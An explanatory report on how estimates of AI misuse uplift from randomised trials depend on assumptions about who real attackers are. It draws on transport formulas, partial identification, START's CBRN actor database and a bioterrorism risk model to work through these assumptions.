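# How estimates of AI misuse uplift depend on assumptions about who the attackers are

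## What does it mean to apply an uplift estimate to real attackers?

AI misuse uplift is the change in people's success at a harmful task caused by giving them access to an AI model. Its size matters to governments and AI developers because a model that makes an attacker much more likely to succeed needs stronger safeguards than one that helps little more than a search engine. The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare how many succeed in each group. The best-documented trials concern biology, but researchers have also run them in cybersecurity and other fields.

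Trial results now inform decisions about releasing models, but the participants are not the attackers those decisions are concerned with. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt in some way with misuse. The median study had 110 participants, and most teams recruited whoever they could conveniently reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Because researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, they use students, professionals or subject experts instead. Paskov and colleagues report that these stand-ins differ systematically from real adversaries in their motivations, incentives and constraints. Anyone who uses a trial to judge the danger from a model must therefore make assumptions about how results from volunteers apply to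 attackers.

### Percentage points and ratios

Two common measures of a trial's result are percentage-point uplift, which is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, and the uplift ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI. A cell culture task was completed by 68.8% of those with AI and 55.3% of those without it, an uplift of about 14 percentage points or a ratio of about 1.24.

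Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* because it has no units and so allows comparison between very different tasks. The ratio becomes infinite when people succeed only with AI, which they treat as a warning that a model has given people an ability they did not have before. But a ratio does not show how often anyone succeeds. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a ratio of 5 but adds only 4 successes per 1,000 attempts, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a ratio of 1.5 but adds 200. Published studies report both ratios and differences. The comparison of past trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, lists ratios such as 2.53 and 4.16 next to tests of differences in average scores. Readers cannot convert a ratio into a difference without the success rate of the group that had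 no AI.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute applies it to help for bad actors with real harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. In the causal sense, uplift is the change that AI access brings about, and it can be negative because volunteers with AI can do worse than volunteers without it.

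### What random assignment buys

Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial alike on average, even in traits nobody thought to record, such as patience or a steady hand. If one group then succeeds more often than chance would explain, access to the AI model is the only remaining explanation. Methodologists call this internal validity. It can still fail, for instance if people in the group without AI secretly use it at home, but a well-run trial gives a sound estimate of the model's effect on the people who took part.

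The trial's estimate applies only to the volunteers who took part, because researchers randomized who got the AI but not who volunteered. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2020) discusses 11 trials of a class of blood pressure drugs in people with chronic kidney disease. The drugs helped patients with high levels of protein in their urine far more than patients with low levels. African Americans made up 6% of the participants, and seven of the trials enrolled none, although the typical causes and features of the disease differ in that group. Pooling the 11 results gives a precise average effect for a mix of patients that does not match any population doctors treat.

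Results change from one population to another because of effect modifiers, which are traits that change how much AI helps the people who have them. Training in biology, skill with AI tools and access to experienced colleagues are obvious candidates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but are still limited by their lack of expertise, that organised groups can turn the same information into working capacity, and that states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects* (Rudolph, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that an analyst needs to adjust only for effect modifiers whose distribution differs between the two populations. If attackers are younger than volunteers but AI helps people of all ages equally,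 the analyst can ignore age.

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unmeasured confounding from unmeasured effect modification. A hidden trait cannot confound a randomised comparison, since it is about equally common in both groups. But the trial's result can still be wrong for attackers if the trait changes how much AI helps and is more common among attackers than among volunteers.

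### The transport formula

Suppose researchers sort people into types, where a type is a combination of measured traits such as "biology degree, little experience with AI". The type-specific uplift is the average uplift among people of one type. The attacker mix is the list of shares: what fraction of real attackers belongs to each type. Uplift among attackers is then the share of attackers of each type times the uplift for that type, added up over all types. In symbols, with p(x) for the share of attackers of type x and u(x) for the type-specific uplift in percentage points:

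uplift among attackers = Σ p(x) · u(x)

A transported estimate is a trial result recalculated for a different population, in this case real attackers. An invented trial shows how much this can change the estimate. In each group, 20 of the 100 volunteers have biology training, while 70% of attackers are assumed to have it.

| | Share of volunteers | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points | Uplift ratio |
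|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Training | 20% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 30 | 2 |
| All volunteers | | | 14% | 28% | 14 | 2 |
| All attackers | | | 24% | 48% | 24 | 2 |

For the volunteers, the formula gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points, which is the trial's headline result. For the attackers, with the same AI model and task, it gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 points.

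Reweighting the volunteers gives the same estimate. Each volunteer gets a weight equal to the share of attackers of that type divided by the share of volunteers of that type, p(x)/q(x). Untrained volunteers get 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and trained ones get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. In the AI group, 16 untrained and 12 trained people succeeded, and their weights add up to 6 + 42 = 48 out of a total weight of 100. In the other group, the 8 untrained and 6 trained successes add up to 3 + 21 = 24. The difference is again 24 points. The two methods agree because q(x) cancels in Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · u(x), which leaves the transport formula. With many traits and few volunteers, analysts have to model either the uplift or the weights, and the two methods can then give different answers.

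Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The 20 trained volunteers in each group now account for 70% of the weight, and by the usual formula for weighted samples, a group of 100 gives about as much precision as 39 equally weighted people. The more the mix of attackers differs from the mix of volunteers, the smaller this effective sample becomes.

In the table, the uplift ratio is the same for volunteers and attackers because AI doubles success for both trained and untrained people. Training is therefore an effect modifier when uplift is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio. If trained people instead succeeded 50% of the time without AI, and the other numbers stayed the same, the pattern would reverse. Uplift would be 10 percentage points for everyone, but the ratio would be 1.56 among volunteers and 1.26 among attackers. (The attackers' ratio is their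 overall success rate with AI, 48%, divided by their rate without it, 38%. Averaging the ratios for trained and untrained people, weighted by their shares among attackers, would give 1.44, which is wrong.) Whether a result carries over to attackers therefore depends on which measure is used.

### What has to be true for it to work

The formula needs every type of attacker to appear in the trial. If a type is missing, its share of the volunteers is zero, and reweighting cannot correct for that. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so an uplift figure for trained biologists would have to come from another source. An analyst can use a statistical model to extend a trend from novices to experts, but the figure for experts then comes from the model. Combining several trials can sometimes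 fill the gap. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of one trial in mild high blood pressure and one in severe, which together cover a population containing both. A novice trial and an expert trial could be combined in the same way.

Applying an uplift estimate to real attackers also requires that people with the same measured traits respond alike, on average, whether or not they are attackers. This is the demanding assumption, and it includes several others. A paid volunteer in a supervised laboratory must benefit from AI as much as a person of the same education working in secret. Being watched must not change the result. The AI must also be the same, which is doubtful if the trial's version lacked safeguards that attackers would face. Asiaee and colleagues list such differences in the treatment, along with effects that people have on one another, as further reasons outcomes can differ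 between a trial and its target population.

Dahabreh and colleagues require only that the average uplift within each type be the same for volunteers and attackers, so trained attackers could still succeed more often than trained volunteers both with and without AI. But if their starting rates differ, the prediction depends on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose AI raises trained volunteers' success rate from 30% to 60%. If trained attackers succeed 45% of the time without AI, adding 30 points predicts 75% with AI, while doubling predicts 90%. At a starting rate of 60%, doubling predicts 120%, which is impossible. *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures* (2024) treats equal ratios as a separate assumption because the ratio and the difference cannot both be the same for two groups when their starting rates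 differ and AI has any effect.

A single trial can't show whether its uplift estimate carries over to real attackers, because nobody observes attackers' outcomes. Comparing several trials provides a partial check. If they all carry over to the same attackers, people of the same type should show the same uplift in each trial. Different results would be evidence against this assumption, but it could still be false if the results match, because all the trials may have recruited the same unrepresentative kind of volunteer.

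### Two doubts that more volunteers cannot settle

The 24-point figure assumes that 70% of attackers have training. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) note in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* that, in general, the distribution of traits in a target population can come from a census, a survey or even a prior, which is a statement of belief. There is no census of future attackers, so the 70% has to come from records of past cases and expert judgement.

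Attackers may also differ from volunteers in traits that no trial measured, and even a perfect register would not remove this doubt. Suppose half of the trained volunteers are persistent and gain 50 points, while the other half soon give up and gain 10, for an average of 30. If only a quarter of trained attackers are persistent, their average uplift is 20 points, and the average for all attackers is 17. An analyst who knew exactly what share of attackers had training would still have reported 24. Persistence could just as easily be more common among attackers than among volunteers, in which case 24 would be too low.

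A larger trial would not reduce either doubt. It would measure the uplift for each type more precisely, but it would provide no information about how many attackers belong to each type or about conditions that only attackers face. Boyarsky and colleagues show this limit with experiments on small loans, using six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons between lending environments, but the analysis uses nine terms to describe those environments, so at least four combinations of effects stay undetermined no matter how many households are added in each country. The problem is worse for an uplift trial in a single laboratory, which allows no comparison between settings.

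### A range in place of a number

Economists use a method called partial identification when data can narrow down the answer to a question but not settle it. Charles Manski began developing it systematically in 1989. The simplest case is a survey with missing answers. If 80% of people respond and half of them say yes, the share of the whole population who would say yes could be as low as 40%, if all the nonrespondents would have said no, or as high as 60%, if they all would have said yes. Surveying more people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. An analyst can get a single figure of 50% by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents, but that figure depends on the assumption as much as on the survey.

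*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its conceivable values but leave more than one. The remaining values make up the identified set. Its upper and lower bounds are sharp if nobody could tighten them without assuming more. Researchers usually start from the data with as few assumptions as possible, then add assumptions one at a time and report how each changes the set. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes this approach in a long review.

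In the two-type example, let s be the share of attackers with training. Uplift among attackers is then 10 + 20s points. If s could be anything, the identified set runs from 10 to 30. Assuming that at least half of attackers have training narrows it to 20 to 30, and assuming that exactly 70% do gives 24. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility says that the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes. He uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for relying on untenable assumptions to extend a result to cases where nobody has data.

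All three answers still assume that attackers respond like volunteers of the same type. Without that assumption, the set of possible uplift values runs from −100 to +100 points, which is the whole logical range, so the trial hasn't narrowed it. Learning anything about attackers requires a limit on how much they can differ from volunteers of the same type, and the dispute is over where to set that limit. The outcome-shift limit Λ of Asiaee and colleagues is one way to state it as a number.

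An identified set is easy to confuse with a confidence interval because both are written as ranges. A 95% confidence interval describes sampling error, which comes from chance in which volunteers took part and which group they were assigned to. For the invented trial, it runs from about 3 to 25 points around the headline figure of 14. With a hundred times as many volunteers and the same success rates, it would shrink to about 13 to 15, but the identified set for attackers would still run from 10 to 30. The narrower interval would be a very precise estimate of uplift for the volunteers, but it would exclude 24, the correct figure for attackers if 70% of them have training and they respond as volunteers do.

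The gap can change how people interpret a real trial. *On the Use of Nonparametric Bounds for Causal Effects* examines a randomised study of a recommendation to wear face masks. Readers could conclude from the confidence intervals that any effect was unlikely to be very large. But bounds that allowed for what the study had not observed were too wide to rule out even moderate positive effects of wearing a mask.

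An identified set also doesn't assign probabilities to the values in it. In the example, the data give no reason to think that 20 points, the middle of the range from 10 to 30, is likelier than 11 or 29. Calling some values more plausible than others requires evidence about who the attackers are.

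## What do records of past attackers show about who they are?

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of people outside government who used or sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In January 2025, it listed 541 people who were active in 47 countries between 1932 and 2024 (Binder, 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). They include terrorists and people with purely criminal motives.

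*Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) explains how START built an earlier version, which covered only chemical and biological cases. The researchers began with lists of known incidents, searched news archives and other open sources for more, and merged incidents that looked like the work of the same people. They then looked for biographical details about everyone named. They left out people who made threats without having or seeking a harmful agent, and most poisonings of a spouse, relative or associate. START later added radiological and nuclear cases and extended the search to June 2024. Its staff used no classified files and interviewed nobody involved in the cases.

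### Lone offenders, cells and groups

Of the 541 people, 184 acted alone, 97 belonged to small cells, and 260 belonged to formal groups. A cell typically has two to nine members who act together without taking orders from a larger organisation. START placed every person in one of these categories, so these figures have no missing data. But the proportions depend heavily on what an analyst counts.

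| What is counted | Lone individuals | Small cells | Formal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 541 people | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| The 363 people outside the "criminal" category | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 593 mostly ideological plots and attacks, 1990–2024 (14% unknown) | 14% | 8% | 64% |
| 215 identified perpetrators in the 2014 version, each group counted once | 50% | about 10% | about a third |

Criminals account for most of the difference between the first two rows, because 136 of the 178 acted alone. The database includes every ideological case that Ackerman and colleagues found, but criminal cases only as far as time and money allowed. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), purely criminal uses of chemical weapons probably outnumber the roughly 400 ideological cases on record. A fuller count of criminals would therefore raise the share of lone offenders above 34%, perhaps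 well above.

Binder reports that 12 lone offenders each killed five or more people, 203 in total, and that all 12 had criminal motives. On this record, an analyst concerned with mass casualties would be wrong to exclude criminals, even though many of them targeted a business rival or an employer.

An uplift trial measures whether people can do a technical task, but most members of a group of attackers never attempt it. Among the 426 named people in the 2014 version, 20% helped produce a weapon and 59% handled logistics. The attacker mix for a laboratory task should therefore reflect the producers, who are presumably better trained than the group's financiers and drivers.

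### Education, with most of the answers missing

Education is the trait in the database closest to what uplift trials measure about their volunteers. START sorts 148 people into four levels: 5 had not finished high school, 38 had a high-school education, 51 had some undergraduate education and 54 had some postgraduate education. The researchers could not determine the education of the other 393.

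Excluding those 393 people and dividing 54 by 148 gives a postgraduate share of 36%. Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 44%. Both figures depend on the assumption that people whose education is unknown resemble those whose education is known.

To see what the data show without that assumption, let m be the share of the 393 who have postgraduate education. The share among all 541 people is then

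(54 + 393m) / 541

The share who studied beyond a first degree is 54/541, or 10%, if none of the 393 did (m = 0), and 447/541, or 83%, if all of them did (m = 1). The database is consistent with any value in between. The range is 73 percentage points wide because 73% of the answers are missing, and it would be just as wide for any other level of education. For example, the bounds for people with at least some undergraduate education are 19% and 92%.

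In *Studying Terrorism Empirically*, Safer-Lichtenstein, LaFree and Loughran (2017) applied these "no-assumption bounds", an idea from Manski, to a database of extremists who radicalised in the United States. They found that estimates of simple probabilities could change greatly depending on how much data was missing and how researchers handled it.

Narrowing the range takes an assumption about m, and each one has to be defended.

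| Assumption about the 393 people | Postgraduate share of all 541 |
|---|---|
| None | 10% to 83% |
| Postgraduates are no more common than among the known cases | 10% to 36% |
| Postgraduates are no more common than among the known cases, and at least half as common | 23% to 36% |
| Postgraduates are exactly as common as among the known cases | 36% |

There is a fair case for the second row. A doctorate is newsworthy when its holder turns out to be a poisoner, whereas few reporters bother to mention that a suspect never went to university. Of the 12 lone offenders who killed five or more people, START knew of only one with an advanced education, and judged from the available reporting that the others probably had none. The 2014 version also points this way: 45% of the 74 people whose education START then knew had at least entered a postgraduate programme, a higher share than in the later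 and larger set. (This is weak evidence, because the two versions don't cover the same cases.)

The assumption looks most reliable for lone offenders tried in open court, and much less reliable for members of an armed group abroad. Binder notes that officials often have little interest in giving the press detailed biographies, and that privacy rules block access to many of the most useful official documents. If a group hides its specialists better than its other members, postgraduates could be more common among the unknown cases than among the known ones.

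More research would reduce this uncertainty, unlike the doubts in the previous section. Each time researchers established the education of another 100 people, the no-assumption range would narrow by about 18 points, whatever they found. Ackerman and colleagues thought 60% to 65% of their cases would benefit from further research. Binder suggests interviewing offenders in prison or after release, but warns that this would be expensive and ethically difficult.

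Uplift in the previous section's invented trial was 10 + 20s points. If postgraduate education stands in for "training" in that trial, the range of 10% to 83% would put uplift among attackers between 12 and 27 points. Using the second row of the table would narrow that to between 12 and 17. But postgraduate education is a rough proxy. Among people whose background START could identify, the most common field was medicine, including pharmacology, and microbiology and chemical engineering were also prominent. This measure would count a pharmacologist and a microbiologist as the same type, though AI might help them by very different amounts.

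### Who never enters the record

These bounds describe only the 541 people in the database, which leaves out anyone START could not identify. Of the 373 perpetrators in the 2014 version, counting each group or lone offender once, 158 were never identified. If the same proportion of individuals were missing from the current database, and their education were also treated as unknown, the range would widen from 10–83% to about 6–90%.

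Unidentified perpetrators may well differ from identified ones. More than three-quarters of the identified perpetrators were eventually caught, and Ackerman and colleagues point out that being caught is closely tied to being identified. Careful attackers presumably leave fewer traces. If skilled attackers tend to be more educated, the database understates how educated attackers are, but nobody has measured this. People who gave up early are also likely to be missing, since a quietly abandoned plot may never be noticed.

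The records also skew toward the United States, where 187 of the 541 people (35%) operated, compared with 42 in the United Kingdom and 28 in Japan. Binder thinks this is mainly because American courts and the reporting around them are relatively open, not because the country has so many more attackers. Any trait that is more common among American offenders will therefore look more common among attackers in general than it is.

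For biological risk, the most serious problem is which weapons the people in the database sought. Of these people, 416 pursued chemical agents and 245 pursued biological agents, with some pursuing both. Slightly over half of the 245 sought toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms and can't spread from person to person. Biological agents featured in only 28 of the 284 completed and attempted attacks in START's separate database of events, and every one of those biological attacks since 2011 has involved a toxin. Binder concludes that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders.

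Chemical attackers are a poor substitute for biological attackers. In the better-documented cases in the 2014 version of the database, 69% of perpetrators who pursued chemical agents ended up using one, compared with 25% of those who pursued biological agents. Biological weapons seem to demand more skill, so the people who make progress with them may be better educated than the typical perpetrator in a database of mostly chemical cases.

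The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Actor Database Search* displays only some of the variables, but researchers can request the full data. An analyst could exclude the chemical and toxin cases, which would leave about 120 people. If START knew the education of 27% of those people, the same share as in the whole database, the estimate would depend on little more than 30 people, few of whom had attempted anything like the tasks in a modern uplift trial.

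### Attackers compared with other extremists

A list of attackers can't show whether education makes anyone more likely to become one. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, made this objection to a well-known analysis of suicide terrorism, whose data contained only cases where groups had used suicide attacks. Without cases where groups had not used them, the data could not support conclusions about causes. Similarly, a postgraduate share of 36% among attackers would suggest that postgraduates were overrepresented if their share among all violent extremists were 10%, but not if it were 40%.

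Guarrieri and Meisel compared people from START's chemical and biological database with violent extremists in another START dataset, which covers people who radicalised in the United States. When an organisation had pursued such weapons, they included only leaders and members who had taken part in the decision. They checked for people who appeared in both datasets, grouped education into the same four levels, and used three statistical methods to estimate which traits were associated with pursuing chemical or biological agents.

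Older extremists were more likely to pursue these agents than younger ones, and students and the unemployed were more likely to than people with jobs. Single-issue extremists were more likely to than Islamist, far-right or far-left extremists. Guarrieri and Meisel found no evidence that education mattered. They also compared each higher level of education separately with high school or less, in case the relationship was not linear, and again found no significant difference.

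They described their sample as small, and Guarrieri told Maryland Today, a university newsletter, that the study was exploratory. A small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose researchers compared 50 plotters with 500 other extremists and found that exactly 20% of each group had postgraduate education. The odds ratio would be 1, meaning no association, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.1. If 20% of all extremists have postgraduate education, that result would be compatible with a share among plotters anywhere from 11% to 34%, a threefold range.

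If a larger study confirmed the finding, analysts could estimate the education of plotters from that of violent extremists in general, who are far more numerous. They would still not know whether education helps plotters succeed, because Guarrieri and Meisel studied who pursues these weapons, not who manages to make one.

### Would people who use AI resemble past attackers?

Almost everyone in the database made their attempt without a capable AI model. The last year with more than ten ideological plots or attacks was 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. The database therefore describes people who thought an attack was worth trying with only their own skills, their associates and whatever they could look up. If AI makes success look more likely, other people may decide to try. Guarrieri told Maryland Today more broadly that advances in technology make it easier for extremists to adopt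 more destructive methods.

An invented example shows why this matters for an uplift estimate. Before AI, 10 untrained and 10 trained people attempt an attack each decade. As in the invented trial, AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 20% for untrained people and from 30% to 60% for trained people. It also triples the number of untrained people who try.

| | Attempts before AI | Successes before AI | Attempts with AI | Successes with AI |
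|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10 | 1 | 30 | 6 |
| Training | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 40 | 12 |

The share of attackers with training falls from 50% to 25%, and average uplift falls from 20 points to 15, but the number of successes triples. An analyst using the historical mix would predict 4 extra successes (20 attempts times 20 points), when the true increase is 8. Using the new mix would still predict only 6 (40 attempts times 15 points), because the transport formula treats the 20 newcomers as people who would have tried anyway. Uplift trials can't detect this increase in attempts, because every participant is asked to attempt the task.

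Some evidence suggests that such newcomers exist. Binder counts 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and in 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. In one case from 2016, a couple based in the United Kingdom planned to use the toxin ricin before turning to a bomb. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may also have considered these weapons and dropped the idea, though nobody has shown this. Sustained help from an AI assistant might keep people going who would otherwise give up because the work was too hard. But the records seldom show why people gave up, and AI would make less difference to someone who found a bomb more reliable.

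The long-run trend gives some reason to doubt that easier access to knowledge brings in many new attackers. According to Binder, ideological plots and attacks have generally declined since about 2000, even as the internet made technical information much easier to find. If lack of information had been the main obstacle, plots and attacks should have risen. The comparison is imperfect because policing changed over the same period and a search engine cannot work out why someone's experiment failed.

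Despite these problems, the record is hard to replace because it covers people who acted on their intentions, rather than survey volunteers or hypothetical adversaries. Whatever the missing answers were, at least 10% of the people in it had postgraduate education and at least 17% did not, which contradicts any claim that past attackers were all novices or all experts.

Carrying that range forward to attackers with AI takes one more number. Let s be the trained share in the historical record, and let r be the factor by which AI multiplies attempts by untrained people, relative to any change among trained people. The trained share in the new mix is

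s / (s + r(1 − s))

With s at 50% and r at 3, the trained share is 25%, as in the example. If postgraduate education again stands in for training, s lies between 10% and 83%, and an r of 3 gives a trained share of 4% to 61%. But r could also be below 1, for instance if AI lets trained scientists who would once have needed collaborators work alone. An r of one third gives a trained share of 25% to 93%. If r could be anywhere between one third and 3, the trained share could be anywhere from 4% to 93%, and analysts can narrow the range for r only by making judgements about people who have not yet attempted an attack, not by consulting records of past attackers.

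## How can expert judgement supply an attacker mix?

Righetti (2025), of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, built a risk model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* to estimate how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become if an uplift trial found a large effect. The model requires expert judgement at almost every step. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who take no orders from a terrorist organisation or a state.

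### Six parameters and three types of people

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money to buy the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as avoiding the police. R is the share who try in a given year, where trying means at least a month of effort. E is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

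He estimates the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Attempts per million people per year, without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
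| Attempts per million people per year, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Laboratory success without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |

(Righetti's tables disagree in places. Some put the laboratory success of others without AI at 0.1%, and some label the last row as the share "caught or stopped", although the figures are success rates.)

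Even the head counts involve guesswork. For PhDs, Righetti multiplied about 2,600 American graduates a year by 16 years, by the 60% he thought could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000, which he raised to 150,000 after rounding and a comparison with private estimates. For others, he assumed a yearly number about twice that of all Americans receiving a bachelor's degree.

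None of the success rates comes from a trial. For the rates without AI, Righetti drew on an earlier panel of 12 experts, a forecasting survey, and error rates in other technical work such as surgery. The rates with AI are for a hypothetical future model. He supposed that a trial had found a rise from 1% to 11% among people with STEM bachelor's degrees, and judged that such a model would also double the rate for PhDs and raise the rate for others to 1%. Even if a real trial found this, the figures for PhDs and others would still be judgements, because neither group would have taken part.

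On these assumptions, the annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

### The attacker mix implied by the model

Righetti does not state an attacker mix, but his numbers imply one. The number of people of each type times their rate of intent gives the expected attempts per year, and dividing by the total gives the shares:

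share of type x = A(x) · R(x) / Σ A · R

Without AI, PhDs make 0.045 attempts a year (150,000 × 0.3 per million), STEM bachelors make 0.6 and others make 2.0, for a total of about 2.6. Multiplying these numbers by the groups' chances of laboratory and operational success gives very different shares.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts without AI | 2% | 23% | 76% |
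| Share of attempts with AI | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| Share of successful attempts without AI | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of successful attempts with AI | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The transport formula needs shares of attempts, because an uplift trial already measures success. But an expert thinking about the most worrying attackers may picture the successful ones. One expert could say that attackers are mostly highly trained and another that they are mostly amateurs, and both could accept every number in Righetti's model if the first meant attackers who succeed and the second meant everyone who tries. Anyone who asks experts for an attacker mix has to specify whether they want shares of attempts or of successes.

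Righetti doubles the rate of intent for STEM bachelors and others in the AI scenario, explaining in a footnote that more people might be willing to try if they knew that AI had greatly raised their chances. He leaves the rate for PhDs unchanged, which fits that reasoning because their chance of success only doubles. The change in intent barely affects the mix but raises the risk considerably. Multiplying the central values gives an annual risk of 0.15% without AI and 1.1% with it, close to his simulated results. If intent had stayed the same, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%, so nearly half of the increase comes from a judgement about motivation. One of his reviewers also considered raising the rates of intent but decided that doing so was too speculative.

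The calculation also treats intent as unrelated to skill within each type. Suppose a tenth of STEM bachelors have laboratory skills and succeed 10% of the time without AI, while the rest never succeed. The average success rate is then 1%, as Righetti assumes. But if the skilled tenth are three times as likely to try as the rest, they make up 25% of the bachelors who attempt an attack, and 2.5% of attempts succeed. Several experts told Righetti that people with more expertise might try more often, because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. He used this to justify a higher rate of attempts for PhDs, but the same argument applies among bachelors, and he suggests that future models should link intent and skill.

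Intent also has the least evidence of any parameter. Righetti estimated that about two people with STEM degrees in the past 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. He converted this to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He also guessed that such attempts might be about as common as publicly known plots by Americans to assassinate their president, which gives roughly 0.1 per million. His figure for people with STEM bachelor's degrees, 0.03, lies between the two.

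His 90% intervals for PhDs and bachelors extend tenfold above and below his estimates, and his interval for others runs from 0.003 to 0.3. If all three rates were wrong by the same factor, it would cancel in the formula and the mix would not change. Only errors in the ratios between the rates matter, but those could be large. Under the most extreme combinations of the intervals' endpoints, PhDs could make up anywhere from less than 0.01% to 41% of attackers, and others anywhere from 9% to more than 99%.

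Past cases provide a weak check. Righetti took 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents from START's database, and about half of them seemed to have a STEM degree. His mix puts that share at 24%. If the true share were 24%, a sample of 13 people would include six or more with such a degree only about 7% of the time. This is some evidence that he gives too little weight to trained attackers, though news coverage may again overstate how common degrees are.

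### What other experts thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) to put their own estimates into the model. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1% without AI (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%), below his own estimates of 0.15% and 1.0%.

The medians don't show how sharply the reviewers disagreed, including about the attacker mix. For several parameters, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. Four reviewers thought that technical training makes people less likely to radicalise, for example because people with such training tend to be better off, while two argued the opposite. One reviewer thought it extremely unlikely that anyone without a STEM background would make a serious attempt. Another objected to giving such people a rate of intent 30 times lower than that of PhDs. If people without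 a STEM background never tried, people with STEM bachelor's degrees would make up 93% of attackers and PhDs 7%, but people without a STEM background would make up 99% if they tried as often as PhDs.

The medians are close to Righetti's figures, but this gives his figures only limited support because all 11 reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered. A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, avoided this problem. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median was 1.25%, or 0.4% if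 AI companies and DNA suppliers also adopted strong safeguards.

Those figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's, since they include laboratory accidents and attackers other than lone wolves. Righetti also used the same survey for some of his inputs, including how long attackers persevere, so his figures are not independent of it. Even the middle half of the answers on laboratory success spanned several orders of magnitude. The respondents thought that PhDs were far more likely than other people to attempt an attack. But Righetti found some of the rates so high that he suspected people had misread the question, and he gave more weight to his comparisons with past violence.

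### Asking for shares that sum to one

Neither group gave an attacker mix as such. An analyst could ask for one directly, but an expert who raises one share then has to lower another. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a set of shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole mixes and not to one share at a time. It has one positive parameter for each type, written α₁, α₂ and α₃, which add up to α₀. The expected share of type i and the standard deviation around it are:

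mᵢ = αᵢ / α₀

standard deviation = √[mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) / (α₀ + 1)]

The total α₀ works like a count of past cases the expert has seen. An expert with a total of 200 is much surer of the mix than one with a total of 20, even if both expect the same shares.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a set of procedures and software for obtaining such judgements. Experts first give their probabilities individually, then discuss the differences as a group. Finally, they agree on the probabilities that a rational impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. Agreement is easier to reach because the experts don't have to adopt those probabilities as their own.

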